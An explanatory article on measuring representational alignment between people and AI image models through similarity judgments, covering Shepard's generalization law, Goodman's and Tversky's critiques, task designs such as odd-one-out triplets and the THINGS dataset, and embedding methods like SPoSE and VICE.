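# Comparing Human and AI Concepts Through Similarity Judgments

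## What similarity judgments reveal about concepts

Similarity judgments are answers to questions about which things are alike, and how much. Psychologists have collected them since at least the 1950s as evidence of how people organize what they know. Few people could describe how their knowledge of animals and boats is organized, but almost anyone can say whether a dog is more like a wolf or a canoe. Researchers now ask AI models the same questions and compare their answers with people's.

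People and AI models sometimes judge similarity differently. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with photographs of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. People left out the canoe, while an image model's similarities made the dog the odd one out. The model placed the cart closer to the canoe, another vehicle, than to the dog. However, the people had also seen a photograph of a deer, which the model had not. They viewed the deer surrounded by eight other images and picked the two most like it. Born and colleagues then treated an image that nobody had picked as the odd one out.

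Such a disagreement could have several causes. The model may have no grouping that puts a dog and a cart horse together, or it may have one that its grouping of vehicles outweighs. The deer may also have caused the disagreement, in which case the person and the model were answering different questions. Some trials have no settled answer even among people. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the easy set "cat, dog, candelabra" with the ambiguous "knife, table, candelabra".

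### Representations and concept spaces

A representation is the internal state that a person or a model uses to encode a thing. In a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, it is usually a vector (a list of numbers). These numbers are activations, the outputs of the network's units when it processes an image or word.

A concept space represents each concept as a point, with similar concepts closer together. An item's embedding is the vector that gives its position in that space. Researchers can use a model's activations as embeddings, but they can't read such vectors out of a person, so they infer the positions from behavior. For example, if someone shown a dog, a cart and a canoe picks the canoe as the odd one out, researchers conclude that the dog and the cart are closer to each other in that person's concept space than either is to the canoe.

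The usual measure of nearness for a model is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a cosine of 4/5, or 0.8. For (1, 2) and (2, 4) it is 1, because they point the same way and length doesn't affect the cosine. For (1, 2) and (2, −1) it is 0. To get a model's odd one out from three images, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues compute the cosine for each pair, find the pair with the highest cosine, and choose the remaining image. If the cosines were 0.5 for cart and canoe, 0.4 for cart and dog, and 0.1 for dog and canoe, the odd one out would be the dog. Because 0.5 and 0.4 are close, a small change in either could make it the canoe instead.

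Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. For similarity judgments, this is how closely two systems agree on the pattern of similarities among the same items.

In discussions of AI safety, "alignment" usually means value alignment, or whether a system's goals and conduct fit what people want. Representational alignment is a different property, and one can exist without the other. A model could match human similarity judgments on every animal and tool in a test and still serve a harmful purpose. The same survey also cites cases in which closer representational alignment did not lead to better performance or more humanlike behavior.

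### Comparing systems with nothing in common inside

A person represents a dog as a pattern of brain activity, while a model may represent it as a vector of several hundred numbers. No number in that vector has an obvious counterpart among the brain's neurons. The same problem arises when comparing two models, because unit 12 in one may be unrelated to unit 12 in the other.

In 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed a way around this, which they called second-order isomorphism. A first-order isomorphism is a resemblance between an object and its representation, such as a square being represented by something square. Shepard and Chipman looked instead for a correspondence between the relations among objects and the relations among their representations. Whatever state encodes a square, it should be closer to the state that encodes a rectangle than to the one for a flash of green light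 or the taste of a persimmon.

Similarity judgments can also be used to compare the concepts of two people, or of a person and a model. Suppose a person rates the similarity of dog and wolf at 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, wolf and canoe at 2, and dog and canoe at 1. Suppose a model's cosines for those pairs are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The scales and the underlying systems differ, but both sets of numbers rank the pairs in the same order, and a researcher can correlate them. With twenty concepts there are 190 pairs to correlate. *Representational geometry*, a 2013 article on comparing brains with computational models, explains that researchers using this method no longer have to work out which unit of one system corresponds to which unit of the other. Shuffling a network's units, or rotating all its vectors together, leaves every cosine unchanged. *The topology of representational geometry* (2025)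 describes correlating two tables of similarities as common practice in brain imaging.

However, a table of similarities does not show where the similarities come from. If one system registered only the color of fruit and another only its taste, both would group strawberries with cherries and lemons with grapefruit, and their tables would match perfectly. A red chili pepper would expose the difference, because only the color system would group it with the strawberries and cherries. High agreement therefore means little until one knows whether the items could have revealed such a difference.

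### Shepard's law of generalization

Agreement about similarity would matter less if similarity had no bearing on what people do with their concepts. The classic reason to think that it has is a law that Shepard put forward in 1987. It concerns generalization, the extension of what someone has learned about one thing to another. Shepard (1994), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, gives it in this form:

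g(d) = exp(−d/k)

Here g is how strongly a response learned for one item carries over to another, d is the distance between the two items in psychological space, and k is a constant that sets how quickly g falls with distance. With k = 2, g is about 0.37 at distance 2, 0.14 at distance 4, and 0.05 at distance 6. Every further 2 units multiply g by about 0.37, so most of the drop happens at short distances.

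The distance has to be psychological because physical measures put similarities in the wrong order. Red and violet light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet they look more like each other than either looks like green. Shepard found the right distances by multidimensional scaling, which arranges items as points so that generalization between two items falls as the distance between their points grows. The procedure does not fix the shape of that fall, so the exponential curve is an empirical finding.

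Shepard shows the curve for two sets of data on colors. The first records how much pigeons trained to respond to one hue responded to others. The second consists of people's similarity judgments, so only the pigeon curve relates distance directly to learned behavior. Shepard had found the same shape for a number of other sights and sounds.

Shepard also derived the law from an argument about what a sensible learner should do. Suppose an animal eats a berry and falls ill. Harmful berries of that kind occupy a region of the animal's psychological space that includes the first berry, but the animal does not know the region's size or boundaries. It has to estimate how likely a second berry is to lie inside too. In one dimension, the region is an interval. If its length is 10, an interval that covers the first berry also covers one at distance 2 with probability 0.8, and one at distance 6 with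 probability 0.4. If its length is 4, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0. Since the animal does not know the length, it has to average over the possibilities. If these are the only two possible lengths and they are equally likely, the average is 0.65 at distance 2, 0.3 at distance 4 and 0.2 at distance 6, a curve that falls steeply and then levels off. Shepard proved that the average is exactly exponential under the assumption about unknown sizes that he considered most reasonable, and close to exponential under other reasonable assumptions.

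On this account, generalizing is a decision. The animal can tell the two berries apart, but it has to decide whether they are the same kind of thing as far as the consequences go.

*Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* extends Shepard's original formulation of the law, which covered only one known example and one new item in a continuous space, to several examples. The exact curve is also disputed. In a reply to a critic, the psychologist Robert Nosofsky (1988) reports data that fit a Gaussian curve better, in which similarity falls with the square of distance, and notes that this runs counter to Shepard. With k = 2, a Gaussian gives 0.78 at distance 1, where the exponential gives 0.61, but only 0.02 at distance 4. Both curves always fall with distance, so they predict the same ranking of items from most to least likely to inherit a response. The evidence comes from pigeons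 and people, so it doesn't show whether an AI model's similarities predict how that model generalizes.

### Similar in what respect?

All of this assumes that two items have a similarity to measure. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), translated into French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argues that calling two things similar means almost nothing until someone names a respect in which they are alike.

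Goodman shows that counting the properties two things share can't measure how similar they are. Suppose the world contained only a dog, a cart and a canoe, and membership in any group of them counted as a property. The dog and the cart would share two properties, membership in the pair they form and membership in the whole trio. The same is true of the other two pairs. In a world of n things, every pair shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so by this count every pair is equally similar.

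Goodman accepts that only important properties should count toward similarity, but argues that their importance depends on the setting and on who is comparing. In his example of luggage at an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice shape, size and color, whereas the pilot cares about weight and the owner about where the bags are going, so they may differ over which bags are alike. Goodman compares similarity with motion, which makes sense only relative to a frame of reference. But while naming the frame completes a statement about motion, naming the respect in which things are similar makes the statement about similarity redundant, since "these are similar in being red" means only that "these are both red".

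Goodman grants that similarity is clear enough within a given setting, and an experiment is a setting. People who are not told in which respect to compare the items still agree well above chance on the triplets that Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues use, so they must share some priorities about which respects matter. These priorities are worth measuring, but they depend on the people and the task as much as on the concepts, and a different question may bring out different ones.

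In the same essay, Goodman describes three discs: one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two share a color, but no color appears on all three. So a tight cluster of points in a person's or a model's concept space does not prove that all its members share a property.

### Asymmetry and context

Goodman relied on argument, while the psychologist Amos Tversky brought experiments. Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) challenges the practice of treating similarity as distance. A distance must be the same in both directions, and the distance from a to c can never be longer than the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. Tversky doubts that similarity follows the second rule, using an example adapted from William James. Jamaica is like Cuba because they are neighbors, and Cuba was like Russia in its politics, but Jamaica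 and Russia are hardly alike.

Tversky had data against the first rule. When 69 Israeli students chose between two phrasings, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. This preference could be a habit of speech, so he also had two groups of 77 students rate the same 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order reversed between the groups. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first. The effect also appeared without sentences, in an experiment with letters flashed for about a millisecond. People mistook a letter for a fuller one that contains it, such as F for E, in 17.1% of trials, and made the opposite mistake in 12.4%.

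Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, treats each item as a set of features:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

The function f measures how much a set of features stands out. Shared features add to similarity, and features that only a or only b has subtract from it. Asymmetry follows if people attend more to the item they are asked about, which makes α larger than β. Suppose f is 5 for the features North Korea and China share, 1 for those only North Korea has, and 4 for those only China has, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 5 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 3.4, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 3.2 − 0.2 = 1.6.

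His results on context are more troubling for anyone who wants a single map of concepts. Students had to pick the country most similar to Austria. The options differed in one place only:

| Options | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| With Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

When people chose the country most similar to Austria from Sweden, Poland and Hungary, they most often chose Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, they most often chose Hungary. Tversky's explanation is that features gain weight when they help sort the options. On this account, having two communist countries in the set led people to group by politics, which put Austria with Sweden, while having two Scandinavian countries led them to group by geography, which put Austria with Hungary. The shift for Austria was larger than the average across all twenty pairs of sets, which was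 9 percentage points. That average shift is reliable but leaves most of the pattern of choices unchanged.

The wording of the question also affects similarity judgments. In one group, 67% of people chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, but 70% of another group chose the two Germanys as the more *different* pair. People knew more about the Germanys, so they could find more common features when judging similarity and more distinctive features when judging difference. Asking for the odd one out may therefore not be quite the same as asking for the most similar pair, even though each answer determines the other.

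Tversky still thought that symmetry held in many contexts and was a useful approximation in many more. But the approximation limits comparisons with AI. Cosine similarity is symmetric by construction, so a model's cosines cannot reproduce any asymmetry in human judgments, whatever the model has learned.

### Attention weights

*Respects for Similarity* (1993) recounts the conclusion that some psychologists drew from Tversky's work: because the weight of a feature changes with context and task, there is no unique answer to how similar two things are. Nosofsky's work offers a way to accept the premise and keep the map. Items stay where they are in one space, and attention stretches or shrinks its dimensions. In a simple two-dimensional version, the distance between a and b is

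d(a, b) = w₁|a₁ − b₁| + w₂|a₂ − b₂|

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1 and stand for the share of attention that each dimension receives.

For example, Austria, Sweden and Hungary can be placed on two dimensions. The first is politics, with 0 for countries outside the communist bloc and 1 for those inside it. The second is geography, with 0 for central Europe and 1 for Scandinavia. Austria is then at (0, 0), Sweden at (0, 1) and Hungary at (1, 0). If politics has a weight of 0.7 and geography 0.3, Austria is 0.3 from Sweden and 0.7 from Hungary. Swapping the weights swaps these distances, even though the coordinates stay the same. The coordinates are made up, but the mechanism can produce the reversal that Tversky observed, and it resembles his own explanation, with dimensions in place of features.

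Weights that can change freely might fit almost any result after the fact. Requiring one set of positions to serve several tasks limits this flexibility. Nosofsky describes a study in which he first derived a spatial arrangement of the items, then used the same arrangement to predict how people would sort them under four different category schemes. According to Born and colleagues, his 1986 work showed that distances with context-specific weights can match human judgments very well. However, changing the weights cannot explain asymmetry, because the distance from North Korea to China still equals the distance back. To tell the two directions apart, a spatial model needs something more, such as a separate term for each item's prominence.

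Attention weights also suggest a way to investigate the trial with the dog, the cart and the canoe. Born and colleagues built a version of their model in which the photograph of the deer determines how much each direction of the space counts. Images with animals in them then moved closer together, vehicles moved apart, and the canoe became the odd one out. This adjustment is more flexible than Nosofsky's because it can stretch the space in any direction, whereas people seem to shift attention only among certain fixed dimensions. The adjustment also had to be learned from human choices, but it was applied to the vectors of an existing image model, so those vectors must already have contained information about what the dog and the cart horse have in common. On this trial, at least, the model's first answer resulted from how that information was weighted, not from its absence.

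## Choosing a similarity task and collecting human judgments

Similarity judgments depend on the question asked and the other items shown, so researchers must choose a task before comparing people with a model. They use at least six tasks, which rest on different assumptions about participants and require different numbers of answers.

### Ratings and arrangements

In a pairwise rating task, a participant sees two items and gives a number for how similar they are. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reuses ratings that an earlier group had collected on a scale from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). Each rating fills one cell in the table of similarities, and no third item on the screen can influence it. Researchers can also show a pair in both orders to look for the asymmetries that Tversky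 found.

The weakness of numerical ratings is that people use the scale inconsistently. Two people who see the same resemblance between a dog and a wolf may rate it 5 and 8, and someone who gives the first pair a 9 has little room left for a closer pair. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected relative comparisons because people find it difficult to score pairs of images consistently.

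People can also arrange images on a screen, placing similar ones close together. One arrangement of 20 images gives 190 distances, so this task yields a lot of data per person. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) reanalyzes face studies, including one in which 1,682 people each arranged 20 faces over about 50 trials. Even so, distances from two halves of the same person's trials correlated at only about 0.3.

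Arranging items on a flat surface may not capture all the similarities a person sees between them. At most three points on a plane can all be equally far apart, so a person who finds a dog, a lemon, a trumpet and a canoe equally unlike one another cannot show it in a single arrangement. The instructions can also affect the results. In the two object studies that Muttenthaler and colleagues use, participants had to form semantically meaningful clusters, which may have led them to make tidier groups.

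### Triplets

The odd-one-out task needs no rating scale, and each choice provides two comparisons. If someone picks the abacus from an abacus, a beetle and a bison, they have judged the beetle and the bison to be more similar to each other than either is to the abacus.

The third item supplies a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. They go together as food when the third item is a table, but if it is wine, the milk may go with the wine instead. If the tomato instead appears with a lipstick and a rock, it could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

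So a single triplet cannot measure how similar a tomato and milk are. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines similarity as the probability that people keep the two together as the third item changes, which researchers estimate from many triplets. The estimate depends on the pool of third items. If people kept tomato and milk together when the third item was any of 80 out of 100 tools, but only 20 out of 100 foods, their similarity would be 0.8 in the tool pool, 0.2 in the food pool and 0.5 in an even mixture. Researchers can use a broad pool to average over contexts, or a pool of only foods to measure similarity among foods.

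In an anchored triplet task, one item is the reference and the participant picks which of two others is more like it. This suits cases with a natural reference, such as a photograph and two altered copies. People took about 3 seconds per answer in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), an early study of small image patches. Each answer provides only one comparison and doesn't show how similar the two options are to each other. The reference also plays a different role from the two options, so Tversky's asymmetries may matter more here. Born and colleagues point out that the odd-one-out task, by contrast, treats its comparisons as symmetric.

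NIGHTS, short for Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarities, is a dataset of this kind. According to *DiffSim* (2024), it contains 20,019 triplets of a reference image and two variations. *LipSim* (2023) describes a second test that the dataset's creators used as a check, in which people saw the reference and one variation and judged whether they were the same or different. Because the options are variations on one picture, NIGHTS mostly measures how alike two images look, so a model could match people closely on it and still group dogs with the wrong animals.

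### Choosing from eight, and comparing pairs

*Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020) gave participants more options per trial. They saw a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the most similar one, then the second most similar. The trial with the deer comes from this dataset. The median trial took 8.3 seconds. Each trial gives 13 comparisons, because participants rank their first choice above seven other images and their second above six. But all 13 depend on two clicks, so one careless click can make several of them wrong.

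The ImageNet-HSJ dataset covers 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection that researchers use to train and test image models. It holds 384,277 trials from 5,572 people. With so many photographs, more than 10³⁶ different trials are possible, and most would be useless. A random trial might show a fire truck, a banana, a squid and a tiara, none of them much like the query, so people would answer more or less arbitrarily.

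Roads and Love therefore chose trials in rounds. They fitted a provisional concept space to the answers so far, looked for trials whose answers should most reduce uncertainty about the space, collected those answers and fitted the space again. This makes better use of participants' time, but the trials are no longer a random sample, so a model's score on them does not estimate how often it would agree with people on random trials. Roads and Love also put a mirror image of the query among the options in four of every 50 trials to detect inattention, and dropped sessions in which participants did badly on these.

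Converting such answers to another format adds an assumption. Born and colleagues turned each trial into six odd-one-out triplets, each made up of the two chosen images and a different unpicked image as the odd one out. This assumes that the chosen images are more like each other than like the unpicked one, a comparison participants were not asked to make. An example from Roads and Love shows how this assumption can fail. A beer bottle may resemble cigarettes because both are age-restricted, and soda because both are drinks. Someone could therefore pick cigarettes and soda as similar to the beer without finding them similar to each other.

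In the most general task, people judge whether A is more like B than C is like D. The four items can all differ, and words and images can appear together. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, had 115 volunteers make 25 of these choices each. Agreement was poor. Of the 161 comparisons that exactly two people judged, the two agreed on 52.8%, compared with 50% expected from coin flips. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.056.

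Li and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to real differences of opinion, but no participant answered the same question twice, so the data can't be used to distinguish stable opinions from guesses. The choice of items may also have contributed to the disagreement. The researchers paired words at random, so people must often have had to compare two pairs of unrelated words.

### How many judgments are enough?

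THINGS, the largest of these collections, is a database of 1,854 nameable object concepts, from aardvark to zucchini. The number of possible questions about them depends on the task:

| Task | Possible questions about n concepts | For 1,854 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rating | n(n − 1)/2 | 1,717,731 |
| Odd one out | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 1,060,412,604 |
| Anchored triplet | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 | 3,181,237,812 |
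| Pair against pair | p(p − 1)/2, for p pairs | about 1.5 trillion |

Collecting a judgment on every triplet is practical for a small set of objects. In *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations*, 45 objects gave 14,190 triplets, which the researchers split into 43 groups of 330, one group per participant. The same approach is impractical for THINGS, which has 1.06 billion triplets. Its workers earned 10 cents for 20 choices and took a median of 2.8 seconds per choice. At those rates, collecting one answer per triplet would cost about $5.3 million and take roughly 96 years of continuous work.

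Zheng and colleagues instead drew triplets at random. After removing unusually fast, biased or empty responses, they had 1,450,119 choices, or about 0.14% of all possible triplets. This small a share can be enough because the answers are not independent. Anyone who knows that wolves are like dogs and that dogs are unlike canoes can guess that wolves are unlike canoes. *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion* (2024) cites a rule that about 2dn log(n) triplets should be enough to place n items in d dimensions with small error. For ten images along one dimension, this is 46 of the 360 possible anchored triplets.

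Zheng and colleagues ended up with 49 dimensions, for which the rule gives about 1.4 million triplets, close to the number they had. However, using the rule requires knowing the number of dimensions in advance, and the cited example uses anchored triplets.

Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) extended the collection in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. The number of dimensions had still been rising as data accumulated, and they projected that it would level off at around 4.5 to 5 million choices. They gathered 5,517,400 choices from 14,025 workers, then excluded 14.8% of the choices, mainly from people who answered too fast or too repetitively. That left 4,699,160 choices from 12,340 people. Each pair of concepts could be shown with any of 1,852 third items, and appeared about eight times on average.

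The extra data improved predictions of similarity within a single category, such as animals or vehicles, on seven of eight other datasets, but did not improve predictions of people's choices on new random triplets. Random triplets are an inefficient way to study finer distinctions within a category because their three items usually come from different categories.

### Controlling the kind of triplet

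*Levels*, a dataset that Muttenthaler and colleagues built from ImageNet photographs, fixes the kind of triplet in advance. Some triplets show images from three different categories, some show three images from one category, and some show two images from one category and one from another. Dog breeds and bird species are overrepresented in ImageNet, so the researchers merged its 1,000 classes into 717 broader ones and sampled evenly from these.

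The 473 participants whose data they kept each judged 330 triplets, and five people judged each triplet. The kind of triplet made a large difference:

| Triplet | Agreement with the majority of the others | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Two images from one category | 89% | 2.0 s |
| All from one category | 66% | 3.1 s |
| Three different categories | 62% | 3.3 s |

People were slowest and agreed least when all three images came from different categories, where they may have had several ways to judge similarity. The noise ceiling, which is the highest score a model can reach, depends on how much people agree. A single score across different types of triplets would therefore depend on the proportion of each type as well as on the model.

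### Words, images and instructions

A photograph shows a particular tomato, with a certain color and background, whereas a participant given only the word has to imagine one. The THINGS similarity task used a single unlabeled photograph for each concept, so an answer about "dog" is about one picture of a dog, and a participant who misrecognized an object was judging something else. *From photos to sketches* ran the odd-one-out task separately for each type of depiction and told participants to guess what an object was if they didn't recognize it.

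Words can represent concepts that are difficult to photograph. In *Taste Metaphors Ground Emotion Concepts Through the Shared Attribute of Valence*, participants chose among words for tastes, colors and emotions. A trial with "green", "blue" and "sour" is easy, but one with "green", "envy" and "unripe" is harder because the words belong to three different categories and are linked by association.

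Instructions can steer people toward appearance or meaning. THINGS participants were told to focus on the object but were given no criterion for choosing the odd one out. *Dynamics of visual object coding within and across the hemispheres* gave the same items to two groups of 21 students, asking one group to pick the item that looks different and the other group to pick the item that is conceptually different.

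Wang and colleagues went further and named the aspect to compare in each question, such as color, pose or background. They collected more than a million votes on about 24,000 image triplets, most of which people judged on several aspects. When at least three of five people answered "can't tell", the researchers dropped that aspect for that triplet. Naming the aspect meets Goodman's complaint, but unlike an open question, it can't show which aspects people consider important when nobody tells them.

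### Which concepts, and whose judgments?

The list of concepts can favor some distinctions over others. Hebart and colleagues note that ImageNet has many images of dogs but no category for people. THINGS is more balanced and includes substances such as sand, as well as body parts. But Hebart and colleagues chose its concepts to represent American English, and they acknowledge that this may leave a bias. The dataset also contains only things that can be photographed, so it cannot show how people organize ideas such as justice or debt.

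Researchers also select the participants. THINGS and ImageNet-HSJ recruited paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. *Levels* required fluent English and an age between 18 and 50. The study of taste words accepted only people in the continental United States whose primary language was English. Li and colleagues recruited through social media and used only English words.

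None of these studies compares cultures, though Muttenthaler and colleagues say that human representations may vary across them. Agreement among a study's participants can't show that people elsewhere would group the same objects in the same way. A model whose similarity judgments differ from those in THINGS might therefore differ from that dataset's participants rather than from people in general.

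Repeated triplets give better evidence that individuals differ. Hebart and colleagues showed some triplets to many people and found that about 68% gave the most common answer on average. They also showed some triplets twice to the same person, whose two answers matched about 86% of the time. Random wavering alone would not produce this gap. If everyone had the same 70% chance of picking the canoe and 30% chance of picking the dog, a person's two answers would match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), less than the 70% who give the most common answer. The higher figure for repeats suggests that people have stable preferences that differ from person to person. However, the repeats came only 16 to 20 triplets later, so some people may have remembered their first answer, and Hebart and colleagues treat 86% as an upper bound.

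Higashi investigated what these individual differences consist of. A model that had seen 20 face triplets judged by one person predicted that person's other choices with 65.0% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for a model that ignored individual differences. For faces, giving each person different weights on a shared set of dimensions was enough to model the differences. These weights resemble Nosofsky's attention weights, but they vary between people rather than between tasks. The result may not hold for objects such as tools and animals, which Higashi did not test.

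### What averaging hides

Most comparisons with AI models pool everyone's answers, and the pooled answers can follow a pattern that no individual has. Suppose three people rank a cucumber, an apple and a lipstick by their likeness to a tomato:

| Person | Closest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | cucumber | apple | lipstick |
| Ben | apple | lipstick | cucumber |
| Cleo | lipstick | cucumber | apple |

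Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people put the cucumber ahead of the apple, two put the apple ahead of the lipstick, and two put the lipstick ahead of the cucumber. The majority judgments form a cycle, so no set of distances from the tomato can reproduce them. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) raises the possibility that apparent inconsistency in a pooled set of image similarity judgments may also come from people who differ but are each consistent. Nobody can check this because the dataset does not identify which answers came from the same person.

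Collecting one answer per question, as Roads and Love did, lets researchers cover more questions but hides disagreement about any one of them. Collecting several answers reveals the disagreement, but researchers can still leave it out of the final data. *AlignFace* (2026), which concerns the similarity of faces, discarded triplets on which between 30% and 70% of people chose the same option. The remaining data are cleaner, but a model can score well on them without being tested on cases that divide people. Wang and colleagues instead kept the proportion of votes for each image, so their data can also be used to test whether a model is uncertain where people disagree.

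## Turning judgments into a spatial model of concepts

To build a concept space, researchers look for positions that would make people's recorded answers likely. Ratings are the simplest answers to use, because each one already estimates how far apart two items are. Multidimensional scaling, which Shepard used for his law, places points so that their distances match these estimates as closely as possible. If people rate the dissimilarity of dog and wolf at 1, wolf and canoe at 4, and dog and canoe at 5, then placing dog at 0, wolf at 1 and canoe at 5 on a line matches all three ratings. The classical version of the method computes the coordinates directly. The researcher squares the dissimilarities, centers the table so that every row and column averages zero, multiplies it by −½ and computes the coordinates from its leading eigenvectors.

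Other measurements can replace ratings. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people searched arrays of objects for the one that differed from the rest. The researchers used 1 divided by the response time as the dissimilarity between the two objects, so pairs that people took longer to tell apart ended up closer together.

When someone picks the spoon as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a spoon, the choice shows that they find the cat and the dog most alike, but it doesn't measure how much more alike they are than the other pairs. Another person may pick the dog. To build a spatial model from such choices, researchers need a rule that converts similarities into the probability of each answer.

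### From similarities to choices

For three items i, j and k, Zheng and colleagues use this rule, known as a softmax:

P(i and j are the most similar pair) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

Here s_ij is the similarity of i and j. The probability that k is the odd one out is the same number. With made-up similarities for the cat, the dog and the spoon, the calculation is:

| Pair | Similarity | exp(similarity) | Odd one out | Probability |
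|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.8 | 2.23 | spoon | 0.46 |
| cat, spoon | 0.3 | 1.35 | dog | 0.28 |
| dog, spoon | 0.2 | 1.22 | cat | 0.25 |

The three exponentials add up to 4.80, so the spoon's probability is 2.23 divided by 4.80, or 0.46. Adding 1 to all three similarities would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between similarities. Multiplying all three by 5 would raise the spoon's probability to 0.88. A larger overall scale therefore means that people choose more consistently.

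Zheng and colleagues measure similarity by the dot product, which is the cosine without the division by the vectors' lengths, partly because cosines between vectors with no negative entries lie between 0 and 1. With cosines, even if two items were identical and the third had nothing in common with them, the rule would give the identical pair a probability of only 0.58. Dot products have no upper limit, so they can represent choices that nearly everyone makes.

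Because Zheng and colleagues pool everyone's answers, a probability of 0.46 can reflect people wavering, people consistently differing from one another, or both. The rule also assumes that the similarity of a pair stays the same whatever else is on the screen. Under this assumption, a third item can draw choices away from a pair but cannot change which features people attend to. In Tversky's question about Austria, changing the third country reversed people's preference between Sweden and Hungary, which a rule of this kind does not allow. A space fitted this way therefore describes an average over contexts.

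### SPoSE

Zheng and colleagues call their method Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding, or SPoSE. It represents each object as a list of numbers, none of them negative, that record how strongly each dimension applies to the object. For example, the cat, the dog and the spoon could have these values on two dimensions:

| Object | Animal | Household |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| dog | 0.7 | 0.4 |
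| spoon | 0 | 0.5 |

The dot product of cat and dog is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.8. The dot products of the other two pairs are 0.3 and 0.2, so these vectors reproduce the similarities used above.

In practice, the researchers have the choices and must find the vectors. They start by giving every object random values on 90 dimensions. For each recorded triplet, the program computes the three dot products and the probability of the answer that the person gave. It then adjusts the vectors to make that answer more likely. If the person picked the spoon, the dot product of cat and dog goes up and the other two go down. After many passes through the data, the vectors settle at values that minimize

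−Σ log P(observed choice) + λ Σ x

The first sum covers all triplets, and the second adds up every entry of every vector. The second term, the sparsity penalty, pushes entries toward zero unless they help to predict choices, and λ sets its strength. Zheng and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and kept the one that best predicted a held-out tenth of the choices. (The formula in the 2019 paper lacks the minus sign, evidently by mistake, since minimizing the formula as printed would make the observed choices as unlikely as possible.)

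The penalty also merges dimensions that duplicate each other. Suppose two objects both have the value 1 on each of two dimensions. These dimensions add 1 + 1 = 2 to the objects' similarity and 2 to each object's penalty. A single dimension with the value 1.41 also adds 2 to the similarity, but only 1.41 to each object's penalty. A penalty on squared values would be the same in both cases, so it would not favor merging them.

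Zheng and colleagues discarded dimensions with values close to zero, which left 49 of the 90 for THINGS. A typical object had non-zero values on 14 of them. The space predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets, where guessing would give 33.3% and the noise ceiling was 67.3%.

A harder test used 48 objects from different categories. Zheng and colleagues removed every triplet containing two or more of these objects from the training data, so the program had to infer their similarities from how each compared with other objects. The inferred similarities correlated at 0.90 with those from a separate experiment that covered all 17,296 triplets of the 48 objects. The best correlation for vectors derived from text was 0.39.

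The dimensions were less stable than these scores suggest. Eleven more runs from different random starting values gave between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, only about 39 matched between any two runs with a correlation of at least 0.8, leaving roughly ten in each run without a close counterpart. Hebart and colleagues, who fitted the larger THINGS dataset, ran SPoSE 72 times and kept the run whose dimensions recurred most reliably in the others. That run had 66 dimensions.

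### VICE

SPoSE needs a lot of data, and its cutoff for discarding dimensions is arbitrary. *VICE* (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings; Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems with a Bayesian version of SPoSE. It uses the same choice rule, but each entry in an object's vector is a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single number. A wide curve means the data leave the value uncertain.

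A Bayesian method also needs a prior, which specifies how plausible each value is before any data come in. SPoSE's penalty amounts to a prior in which larger values are steadily less plausible. But when Muttenthaler and colleagues examined SPoSE's two most important dimensions, they found many values near zero and the rest spread over a wide range. They therefore chose a "spike-and-slab" prior, which mixes a narrow and a wide bell curve:

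p(x) = π N(0, σ²_spike) + (1 − π) N(0, σ²_slab)

N(0, σ²) is a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ, and π is the share of the narrow curve, the spike. The best settings for THINGS were π = 0.6, with standard deviations of 0.125 for the spike and 0.5 for the slab. Using two curves separates whether a dimension applies to an object from how strongly it applies, which SPoSE's penalty combines.

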